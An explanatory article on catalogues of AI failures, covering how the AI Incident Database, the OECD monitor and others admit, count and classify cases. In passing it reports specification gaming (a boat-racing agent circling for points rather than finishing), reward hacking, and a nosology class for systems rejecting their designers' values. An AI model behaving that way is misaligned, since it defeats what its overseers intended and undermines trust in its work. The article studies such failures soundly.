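# Catalogues of AI Failures: Can They Be Scientific Without Predicting, and What Would Make Them Reproducible?

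## What a catalogue of AI failures is, and what is in dispute

A catalogue of AI failures is a systematic collection of cases in which an AI system harmed someone, nearly did so, or behaved in a way nobody wanted. Its maintainers describe the cases and classify them, for example by kind of harm or technical cause. They mostly don't make predictions. The best-known catalogue, the AI Incident Database, is open to anyone online. One of its recent entries shows how a failure gets into a catalogue.

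On 9 November 2026 the Japanese city of Toyooka started passenger trials of a self-driving bus. At 11:31 that morning the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. It was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, and nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and posted a notice of these facts on its website, listing the cause as unknown. Cataloguers call such a notice a *report*, meaning one document, usually a news article, that describes a failure.

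By mid-November the database's editors had filed the notice under Incident 1825. The number identifies the crash, not the notice. If a newspaper covers the crash next month, or the city publishes the cause, the editors should attach the new document to 1825 rather than create a new incident. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, and Sean McGregor, its founder, write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) that "a report is evidence", while the numbered incident is the editors' own short account of what happened. Some incidents have many reports; Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 in 2020.

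Each incident's row in the database has columns for the system, its developer, the organisation that deployed it, and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. Other people can add further classes. One of the first sets they added included the question of whether the event caused harm or was a near miss, which can be hard to decide. The Toyooka bus hit a wall, so something was presumably damaged, but everyone walked away. One person might call that harm to property and another might call it a near miss. On the AI Incident Database's page for that set of classes, 41 incidents are labelled as harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

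Software can also do all of the cataloguing. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has an entry from October 2026 about an AI-generated picture of a five-legged bear. The picture spread on social media in the Romanian town of Câmpina, and the authorities sent out an emergency alert before they realised the bear wasn't real. The monitor's software wrote the summary and classified the event. It recorded psychological, economic and public-interest harm, listed the general public and government as the affected parties, and entered "content generation" as the system's task. It also generated a paragraph of reasons for classing the event as an incident.

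### The terms

An *incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or, in some catalogues, near harm. Atherton and McGregor's definition covers both and includes the word "alleged", because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true. The word has a different meaning in aviation, where a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but the same fire is an "accident" if it burns somebody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

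A *hazard* is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database files hazards separately, as "issues". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the usual term and planned to update the database to match, but its October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

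A *case* is one entry in a catalogue, whatever the catalogue counts. A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of defined classes into which cases are sorted. A *coder*, which can be a person or a language model, assigns cases to classes using a *codebook*, the written rules for applying the classes. A taxonomy isn't usable without a codebook. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers a general framework for describing harm and tells users to customise it before they apply it to any data. Users have to specify each component closely enough that a coder can find the needed information in the available sources.

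### Three kinds of collection

Collections of AI failures differ in what a single entry stands for, and it's easy to mix them up.

Some catalogues record events, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies these two as the prominent, actively maintained ones, both drawing mainly on news and trade media. The OECD's monitor also records events, but it lists hazards alongside incidents, so many of its entries describe nothing that went wrong. One entry from December 2026, about interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could drive humanity extinct, is labelled a hazard and has "Physical (death)" listed under "harm types".

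Other collections list faulty behaviours, each of which may have occurred once or many times. The plainest examples are lists of *specification gaming*, where a system does what its instructions or scoring literally reward but not what its designers wanted. In one often-cited case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. These lists mostly record events that happened, though often in a game or laboratory where nobody could be harmed. A *nosology* is a taxonomy modelled on the classification of diseases, and it treats each faulty behaviour rather like a disorder with its own name and symptoms. Its entries are classes of behaviour, which an author can include because people have observed them or because they seem likely to occur.

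Other catalogues list possible risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks described in published documents, whether or not they have led to an event. *From Incidents to Insights* nevertheless lists the Repository among "incident databases". The mistake is understandable because the same MIT project also runs an AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports along five taxonomies. Two of these come from the Repository. The same class names can therefore refer to alleged events or possible risks, and readers have to check which of them a chart is counting.

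What a count of entries means depends on the kind of catalogue. The total in a record of events might be the number of times something happened. Ten entries in a nosology mean that its author distinguished ten disorders. A list of risks grows whenever someone publishes a new concern, even in a year when no system fails.

### A short history

McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started collecting AI failures in late 2018, according to his 2026 blog post *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He began with a spreadsheet, which he called "a humble spreadsheet" in the slides for a workshop talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), and needed a word for its entries. He settled on "incidents" because "accidents" and "failures" left out harms that people intend, "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" weren't events, and "crashes" was too specific. Other people, among them Catherine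 Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, already kept lists on Google Docs and GitHub. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) objected that users had to page through links and that each list reflected one person's view. He drew on two models. The first was aviation's shared records of accidents and incidents, which he credited with much of the industry's growing safety (deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970). The second was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, or CVE, which numbers every publicly disclosed software vulnerability so that everybody can refer to the same one, and which had 141,076 entries when he wrote the paper. The AI Incident Database copied CVE's numbering closely, but it had to rely on press reports instead of the flight data and expert investigations behind aviation's records. It launched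 publicly in November 2020 through the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund.

The first complete taxonomy followed in July 2021, when CSET defined a set of classes and applied it to every incident in the database. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) presented it as one view among several, because reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. The OECD has since built its automated monitor, MIT has applied language models to the database's reports, and specialists have set up narrower collections, such as one for political deepfakes and one for AI lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reporting to the authorities, but only for the most serious cases. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would pool their own incident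 data, but in June 2026 he conceded that this hadn't happened as planned. He blamed liability, because a company that records the harm its product did may create evidence for lawsuits against it. The catalogues therefore still depend mostly on what becomes public, although companies understand their own failures best.

### How large the catalogues are

The catalogues' maintainers report size in different units, and any figure goes out of date within weeks. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) gives an exact count for the AI Incident Database on 13 January 2025, the day its researchers downloaded every incident.

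| Catalogue | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2020 | over 1,000 reports | McGregor |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | over 750 incidents, over 3,000 reports | Paeth and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database | 13 January 2025 | 874 incidents | *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* |
| AI Incident Database | 14 May 2026 | 6,173 reports | McGregor |
| AI Incident Database | mid-November 2026 | highest incident number seen: 1828 | AI Incident Database |
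| AIAAIC Repository | May 2025 | "hundreds of incidents" | *From Incidents to Insights* |
| OECD monitor | about 30 April 2026 | about 14,636 incidents and hazards | OECD |
| OECD monitor | about 2 December 2026 | about 19,565 incidents and hazards | OECD |

The number 1828 isn't an exact count of incidents, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers, but it is good enough for a rough comparison. The AI Incident Database issued about 360 new incident numbers from the end of April to mid-November 2026. The OECD's monitor added about 4,900 entries from the end of April to the start of December. The database relies on a small group of human editors, while the monitor uses software that reads the news and also includes hazards, so the gap isn't evidence that the two disagree about how much harm AI did in those months.

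### The two questions

It is disputed whether sorting past cases can be scientific if nobody uses the result to forecast. McGregor built the database to answer a practical question, "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?" His example was a product manager designing a recommender for children, who searches the database, finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and writes stricter requirements. The manager doesn't need to know when the next such failure will come, but she does need new failures to resemble old ones, which is already a modest assumption about the future. A critic can reply that science has to be able to turn out wrong, and that a list which predicts nothing never can. The database's maintainers haven't settled the matter either. McGregor's slides of May 2026 list forecasting among the topics still to work on.

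The other question is what it would take for someone else, starting from scratch, to produce the same catalogue. In a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's contributor table, one editor, Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents, more than half of all the incident numbers issued by then. Introducing the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explained that a cluster from Kosovo came from his own curiosity. Reports of manipulated media around the country's election had led him to work backwards through the local coverage. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. An equally diligent editor who was curious about a different country would have added different incidents.

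People who reuse the numbers don't always repeat such warnings. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts yearly totals from 2012 to 2024. The totals come from the AI Incident Database by way of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. Our World in Data notes that incidents are under-reported and that the database's totals for past years keep changing, but others can easily copy the chart without these notes. McGregor reports that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis for a story that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) counts central banks and intergovernmental organisations among those who rely on the database, though he was appealing for money and had every reason to emphasise its reach.

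Whether a trend goes up or down can depend on the denominator. According to the OECD's monitor page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

For these uses, reproducibility matters more than prediction. The product manager can learn from Incident 1 even if no one can forecast the next incident. A central bank that wants to know whether AI fraud is rising needs more than a good example. It needs changes in the yearly count to reflect changes in fraud rather than changes in which newspapers an editor reads.

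## How cases are found, admitted and counted

The AI Incident Database started with Google searches. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, took search terms from links that two earlier collectors had compiled, then read the promising results on the first three pages of each search. Yoon left out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless. The maintainers advise readers to treat the database as representative of "public incidents", meaning those reported in the popular or research press, not of every failure known in the industry.

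Anyone can now submit a case through a web form. The submitter enters a report's web address, title, authors, dates and full text and, optionally, the number of an existing incident. An editor then reviews the submission. Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka analysed a March 2025 copy of the database in *From Incidents to Insights* and found that most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors, so largely the same people find the cases and decide whether to count them.

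### The admission test

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask about a submission:

1. Did a specific event happen, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even without knowing the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did the event cause harm, or credibly come close?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

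To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose a company gathers its employees' data for an AI project and leaks it through bad access controls. The editor leaves the case out because AI played no part in the leak itself.

An event must involve some harm to count as an incident, though the bar is fairly low. A legal citation invented by a chatbot is an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but normally just a product error if the lawyer catches it in a draft. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people doesn't count unless it leads to something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care.

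An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule excludes many trivial scares, though it also means that the database should contain few examples of built-in safeguards working.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that most decisions about admitting a case depend on whether somebody has alleged harm, since an allegation is enough. One headline that didn't qualify was about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy, which hadn't yet harmed anyone. Another was about small changes to street signs that could fool machine-learning systems, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

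By 2022 a backlog of such reports had built up, and the editors created the category of *issue* (the database's word for a hazard) to hold them. The hardest ones concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but McGregor and colleagues were waiting for a known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian before they would create an incident. They recognized that someone could reasonably object that the harm has already happened if the system violates people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination just by operating. On the other hand, the guards might do the same harm without the software, in which case the system fails the causation question. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without deciding whether the system had caused harm.

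The rules for admitting incidents also change, so two incidents admitted a few years apart may have met different criteria. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls the criteria "adaptive", and Atherton and McGregor treat their rules as defaults that editors can depart from when following them would make a record less accurate or fair.

### When several events share a number

Once a report qualifies, the editor searches for an existing incident to attach it to. Lawsuits, recalls, apologies and regulators' investigations normally belong with the event that led to them.

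Repeated failures of the same system are harder to handle. Each new incident takes an editor's time and further work to classify, and a popular chatbot can produce thousands of similar failures. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the *variant*, an incident that involves the same system as a known one, has the same causes and produces similar harm. Under their extended numbering, an identifier would give the database, incident and variant in that order, so "AIID:101.3" would be the third variant of Incident 101. In the checkpoint example, the first misidentification would get an incident number and each later one would become a variant of it.

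This saves work but changes what the total means. Applied strictly, the rule would add one incident to the total whether a system harmed one person or harmed 5,000 people in the same way. But editors don't apply it strictly. Atherton and McGregor allow a new incident number where a variant would obscure distinct actors, places or historical significance. They also allow an influence campaign and a notable episode within it to have separate numbers, which counts the episode twice.

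Tesla crashes show how uneven the counting can be. *From Incidents to Insights* counts 41 incidents relating to them in just one of its categories. But Incident 711, which Paeth and colleagues cite, is about a regulator's investigation following more than a dozen fatal accidents. A single incident number can therefore represent one crash or more than a dozen fatal ones. The total is the number of records that editors thought worth keeping separate, and I don't think it measures the number of harmful events or distinct kinds of failure.

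### The OECD's automated pipeline

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* mentions no human editor in its description of the monitor's procedure. The monitor has used this procedure since November 2024, when it replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is reprocessing the earlier entries to match.

The news articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the roughly 1,000 events a day that carry an AI-related tag, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".

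Two language models then filter the events. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o checks the rest and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. It applies the OECD's definitions, which differ from the AI Incident Database's in requiring actual harm for an incident. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the database's editors would file an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, the case looks like a hazard, provided that the attempt did no other harm.

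A summary may be misleading, so the software runs the same two-step check on the individual articles and gives the event whichever label is most common among them. If GPT-4o has labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies as either, the software reclassifies the event as unrelated. News outlets often rewrite each other's stories, which weakens this check because three articles may contain only one reporter's account.

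Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other metadata, including the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles from different outlets, which the software chooses by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so facts that emerge a month later won't be in it.

The last step is to check for duplicates. The software turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

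cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the magnitude of each list, so only their direction matters. A value near 1 means the two summaries point in almost the same direction. The software finds the ten existing entries closest to the new one, and o3-mini classifies whether it belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it is added to the monitor as a separate entry.

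The monitor only adds articles to an event for four days. This captures the peak of the coverage, but the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Many AI failures stay in the news for much longer. A crash can lead to a lawsuit after six months and a verdict after three years, and the monitor could list these as three events where the AI Incident Database would have three reports under one incident number. The duplicate check might catch some of these, but a summary of a trial may not be very similar to a summary of a crash.

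It isn't clear how many entries the pipeline produces. The method page gives an average of around 10 incidents or hazards a day in its summary table and 30 a day in a note below it, with no explanation of the difference. The monitor's totals for the end of April and the start of December 2026 imply about 23 a day, though reprocessing old entries could have affected those totals. One of the published figures may be out of date, or they may come from different stages of the process. Either way, a threefold discrepancy in its reported output is a bad sign in a monitor that is supposed to provide evidence for policy.

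The AIAAIC Repository works more like the AI Incident Database. Its maintainers invite the public to submit cases, then filter the submissions and publish the result for free. Its name includes "controversies" as well as incidents, so a dispute about a system can be grounds for an entry.

### Four things that make incidents hard to edit

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and picked out those that were hard to handle under its editing rules. They sorted the problems into four overlapping groups but don't give the number of incidents in each, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

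Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. A disinformation campaign may run for years, changing its content and moving between platforms. Editors can give a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, its own incident number because there is enough reporting on it. But journalists have merged much of the rest into one long story that lacks the details editors would need to separate the episodes.

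Other failures repeat. A translation system can make the same gender-biased mistake for any number of users, and even a low rate of made-up answers in a chatbot with millions of users will affect thousands of people. If a catalogue's editors had a legal duty to record every instance, they would need a quick way to group them. Editors who select cases, as those of the AI Incident Database do, need fewer entries but have to decide which cases to include.

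Harm to society at large may not show up in any individual. Incident 348 concerns claims that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It's hard to name a viewer whom this harmed, or to say how much. Paeth and colleagues accepted such cases as incidents while admitting that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. In the current guide, which seems stricter, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an issue if the source doesn't identify any events, so Incident 348 might not get an incident number if somebody submitted it today.

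Editors cannot establish some facts about an incident. The developer may know which version of a model was running but keep it private, or nobody may know because the system never logged its outputs or somebody destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues point out that compulsory reporting would help with secrecy but not with lost information. To decide whether an AI system caused harm, editors also have to judge what would have happened without it, which no document can record directly.

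### One scandal or thousands of incidents?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, raises all of these problems. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations put families under severe financial strain, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues couldn't establish when the algorithm became part of the process. They also couldn't say when the harm ended, or whether it had, since the harm to a family that lost a child to foster care continues after the ministry corrects its records.

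The database records all of this as one incident. There is a good case for giving each family its own entry, because each received its own accusation and suffered its own losses. If a single wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error deserves a number, a single wrongful fraud accusation seems to deserve one too.

But if there were 10,000 families, recording one incident for each would have given this scandal roughly ten times the 962 incidents that the whole database held in March 2025. The Netherlands would have dominated any chart of AI harm by country. The editors would also have had to find a source and answer the causation question for each family. Even if it is clear that the algorithm led officials to accuse more people than they otherwise would have, it may be impossible to say whether they would have accused a particular family anyway.

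The variant rule offers a compromise. The families' cases involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms, so each could be recorded as a variant of Incident 101. The incident total would stay at one, and individual families could still be counted as variants. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor take a similar approach. They would allow a separate incident for a family whose story has its own documentation and is useful to retrieve, but they warn against creating records merely to multiply them. They would date the umbrella incident to the earliest documented discriminatory decision, so years of harm would be recorded under a single date.

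I think this database should count the scandal as one incident. Its purpose is to stop failures from recurring, and an official who is about to buy a fraud-detection system learns as much from one good account as from 10,000 similar ones. But this way of counting doesn't suit anyone who wants to know how much harm AI has done, because the scandal weighs the same as one faulty court filing. A field for the number of people harmed would help where somebody knows that number.

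### What the news leaves out

Both pipelines depend on journalists, who favour surprising or controversial stories over representative ones. Richards, Benn and Zilka add in *From Incidents to Insights* that harms nobody has yet investigated or described are likely to be missing altogether. Only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language reports. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to miss harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration (as the Dutch scandal did at first).

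The editors' own interests also affect which incidents are included. The database has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards, Benn and Zilka suspect that this focus partly reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. The number of reports on an incident also doesn't show how much attention it got. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for more articles stopped when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out.

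Other industries can better estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Such an estimate requires independent evidence of unreported cases, which a catalogue of news stories can't get from its own entries. Missing cases also make trends harder to interpret, because news coverage can change even if the amount of harm stays the same.

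News reports also lack technical detail. Critics of the AI Incident Database have argued that a developer can't avoid repeating a mistake if the only account of it is a newspaper article that doesn't explain what went wrong inside the system.

### Why companies and governments share little

The liability that McGregor blames for the companies' silence comes from tort law, which lets people sue for damages when someone has wronged them. A plaintiff has to show harm, and an incident record is by definition a record of harm. The most useful thing a company could give a safety researcher is an honest, detailed account of what went wrong and why. A plaintiff's lawyer would also want that account most, and may be able to get it by demanding the company's internal documents during a lawsuit.

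The legal danger has been growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information as incident reports without being labelled as harm.

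He thinks governments hold back for a related reason. They have collected security vulnerabilities for decades, and hardly anyone objects, because both companies and the public benefit. A public collection of harms would make powerful companies easier to sue, so those companies can be expected to fight it. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. H.R. 9333, a bill that reached the US Congress in June 2026, is meant to define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and to establish a path to federal reporting. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities.

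This account comes from experience, not a study, but it fits the companies' incentives. I doubt liability is the whole explanation, though. Airlines get sued too, yet aviation has excellent records, partly because US law requires the industry to report accidents. Liability explains why companies don't volunteer their records, but not why nobody makes them hand the records over, which is a political choice.

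Requiring companies to report failures also has difficulties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* separates two goals, learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them, and finds that few reporting systems achieve both. A company won't volunteer a mistake to a regulator that might fine it. McGregor and colleagues hoped that the category "issue" would help, since a company could disclose a problem without conceding that it was an incident, and leave its classification until later.

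### Studying the responses instead

Richards, Benn and Zilka accept the criticism that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original, aviation-inspired mission, and they don't expect companies to supply the missing technical information. From 2023, the database's editors tagged reports that contained an official response from a developer or deployer, hoping to get better technical information from companies. *From Incidents to Insights* finds 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents, but only five reports meet the editors' own definition of a response. One of the five is Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The companies promised to learn and improve but didn't explain what they had learned.

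Of the other 158 reports, some quote a company's spokesperson blaming a supplier or a customer, and many record what victims, parents, police and legislators did next. Richards, Benn and Zilka propose using the database as evidence of these responses. Newspapers are a decent source on who complained, who apologised and who called for a new law, though a poor one on why a model failed.

The researchers sorted all 962 incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and deployer were known, and then compared the incidents that had responses with those that didn't. Responses were more common when the developer and deployer were both unknown. Such incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Incidents in which the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database and only 33% of those with responses. Four-fifths of the unattributed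 incidents involved deepfakes, and the researchers suggest that people pushed harder for new laws because they had no one to hold to account.

This avoids the problem of missing technical detail, but I don't think it avoids the problem of selection. The 29% is about 14 incidents. When nobody knows who built or used a system, there can't be an official response from them, so the tags on those incidents must be recording other people's reactions. The comparison is therefore partly between different kinds of response. The incidents with the most responses also had far more reports attached, which gave the editors more chances to find a response to tag. Richards, Benn and Zilka rightly don't treat the number of reports as a measure of attention, because it depends on how long a submitter kept looking, but the number of responses depends on that too. They also want to learn from cases where the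 expected outcry never came. The problem is worse there, because an outcry that no submitter looked for would also be missing from the database.

Their approach works better on single cases. In Incident 597, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among the students. The reports are detailed enough for a reader to follow the reaction step by step. A parent wrote to other parents, who met and demanded more from the school. The police investigated but couldn't recover any of the images. One 14-year-old student started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to lobby for a new law. New Jersey committed to drafting legislation, and two members of Congress, one from each party, reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. This account is informative even if the database missed every other school where the same thing happened.

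## How cases are sorted into classes

In October 2017, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested him. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 72. A civil-rights lawyer might correctly file it under wrongful arrests, and an engineer under translation errors.

### What a taxonomy has to settle

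Anyone designing a taxonomy has to choose what its labels apply to. In Incident 72, the label could apply to the arrest, the translation system, or the system's tendency to mistranslate greetings, which may have affected thousands of posts that no police officer read. The designer also has to choose a dimension to sort by, such as the harm, the cause, the system's behaviour or its risk level under the law. Two people who agree on every fact of a case can still put it in different classes if they sort by different dimensions.

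The designers then have to decide whether a case can belong to more than one class. In CSET's early scheme, some fields allow only one class per incident and others allow several, as the counts on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page show. Each incident gets one severity level, and the severity counts add up to 99. The counts for perception, cognition and action add up to 203, because one system can do all three. A reader who assumed that the 80 cognition incidents and the 66 perception incidents didn't overlap would think CSET had classified at least 146 incidents, rather than about 100.

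Coders also need a rule for facts they can't establish. CSET's coders could choose "unknown/unclear" when they couldn't tell what inside the system had caused an incident, and they did so 22 times. But in the field for deaths, they enter "false" if there is no evidence that anybody died, so a death that no journalist reported is recorded as no death. That may be reasonable for deaths, which journalists tend to notice, but it would be a bad rule for psychological harm.

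### One mistranslation under several schemes

CSET's early scheme is mostly about harm. Under its definitions, a coder would probably record Incident 72 as an accident that harmed civil liberties. Severity is harder to code because one wrongful arrest could be "minor", which includes limited damage to civil liberties, or "moderate", which means that civil liberties were "materially affected". The levels also mix actual harm with near misses, so a self-driving car that almost kills a pedestrian but hurts no one can count as "severe", while the arrest, which did hurt someone, can count as "minor".

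CSET's general framework for describing harm separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred from harm that might have occurred, according to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of AI incidents that reviews earlier taxonomies. A broken leg is tangible, for example, and a loss of privacy is intangible. An arrest is hard to classify because it combines detention, which can be observed, with the loss of a right, which can't. Users who adapt the framework have to write their own rule for such cases.

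None of this would help an engineer fix the translator. CSET's early scheme does have a field for causes, but the classes in that field are broad. "Specification" means the system didn't do what its designers or operators intended, "robustness" means something in its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" means nobody could properly monitor or control it. A mistranslated greeting arguably fits the first two.

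Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed a more technical scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures, for cases that outsiders know only from public reports. As Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain, it consists of three linked taxonomies: what the system was for, how its developers built it, and why it failed technically. Coders can add new classes as they go. Incident 72 is the worked example. Its goal, "Translation", comes straight from the news reports. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and consults people who know the technology, to work out how the system was probably built. The paper writes this step as

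*M* | *I*, *G*, *M*<sub>H</sub>, *T*

The coder infers the likely methods *M* from the incident's reports *I*, its goal *G*, the methods recorded for similar past incidents *M*<sub>H</sub>, and the technical community's knowledge *T*. The coder then repeats the search with these methods included and infers the likely causes of failure. The available classes include "Transformer Neural Network" among the methods and "Distributional Bias" among the causes.

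Coders mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure. They also link it to a passage in the reports and can explain their reasoning in a comment. In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". On average, coders gave each of these incidents 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes, the category for which they had the least direct evidence.

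Looking up similar incidents can also spread guesses. If a coder guesses that one translation failure came from distributional bias, the next coder will find that guess in the records and may repeat it. After ten incidents, the database could appear to contain ten pieces of evidence for what began as one person's guess. Anyone counting causes should therefore count the "known" labels separately.

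The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy sorts cases by the entity responsible (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Incident 72 would presumably be "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". Despite the taxonomy's name, these labels don't explain why the failure happened, and they equally fit the Toyooka bus that hit a stone wall. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts by the area of hazard or harm, so a coder would probably look for a class about false information for Incident 72.

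*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* argues that MIT's causal classes are too coarse to distinguish a developer's mistake from one by the organisation using the system, or a fault in the training data from a fault in planning. The paper's own scheme, built from 202 privacy and ethical incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, has 13 types of incident across four stages of a system's life. It also records who was responsible for the incident and who disclosed it. Recording who was responsible would suit Incident 72, where the police chose to act on a machine translation, because the single label "AI" leaves out the police.

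A regulator might prefer to sort cases by legal risk level. The EU's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's intended use, so a coder can't work out the level from the harm. For example, a translation feature on a social network would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class even after it had led to someone's arrest.

### Which taxonomies the database accepts

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for choosing which taxonomies to accept. A new taxonomy has to fit the incidents or hazards in the database, and it shouldn't largely duplicate an existing one. Its designers should have relevant expertise and document how they chose the classes. The definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, and the number of classes should be manageable. Other principles concern political neutrality, licensing, and formats that software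 can read.

The maintainers also prefer groups that have already applied their taxonomy to the relevant incidents and will keep doing so. This is sensible because applying a taxonomy takes far more work than proposing one, and a chart based on incomplete labels mostly reflects which incidents the coders labeled.

The policy doesn't require anyone to measure whether independent coders choose the same labels, although that would be the obvious way to check that the definitions are clear. It also instructs designers not to blame the parties involved. That is hard to reconcile with having classes for responsible entities, which are among the most useful information a taxonomy can record about a case like Incident 72.

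### Thirty-two disorders for machines

Some catalogues borrow from psychiatry. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) lists 32 dysfunctions, each with an English and a Latin name. "Synthetic Confabulation", or *Confabulatio Simulata*, is its term for hallucination, when a model makes up plausible falsehoods. The paper sorts the dysfunctions into seven groups, ranging from failures of knowing to failures of valuing, in which a system reinterprets or rejects the values its designers gave it.

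*Psychopathia Machinalis* started with failures that researchers had already named, such as hallucination and reward hacking. It then collected public accounts of strange AI behaviour from laboratories, preprints, blogs and journalism, looked for recurring patterns, and matched them to human psychopathology. Finally, it revised the list so that each entry was a persistent behaviour that significantly impaired the system's function or alignment and had a plausible and distinct cause specific to AI, though that cause did not have to be demonstrated.

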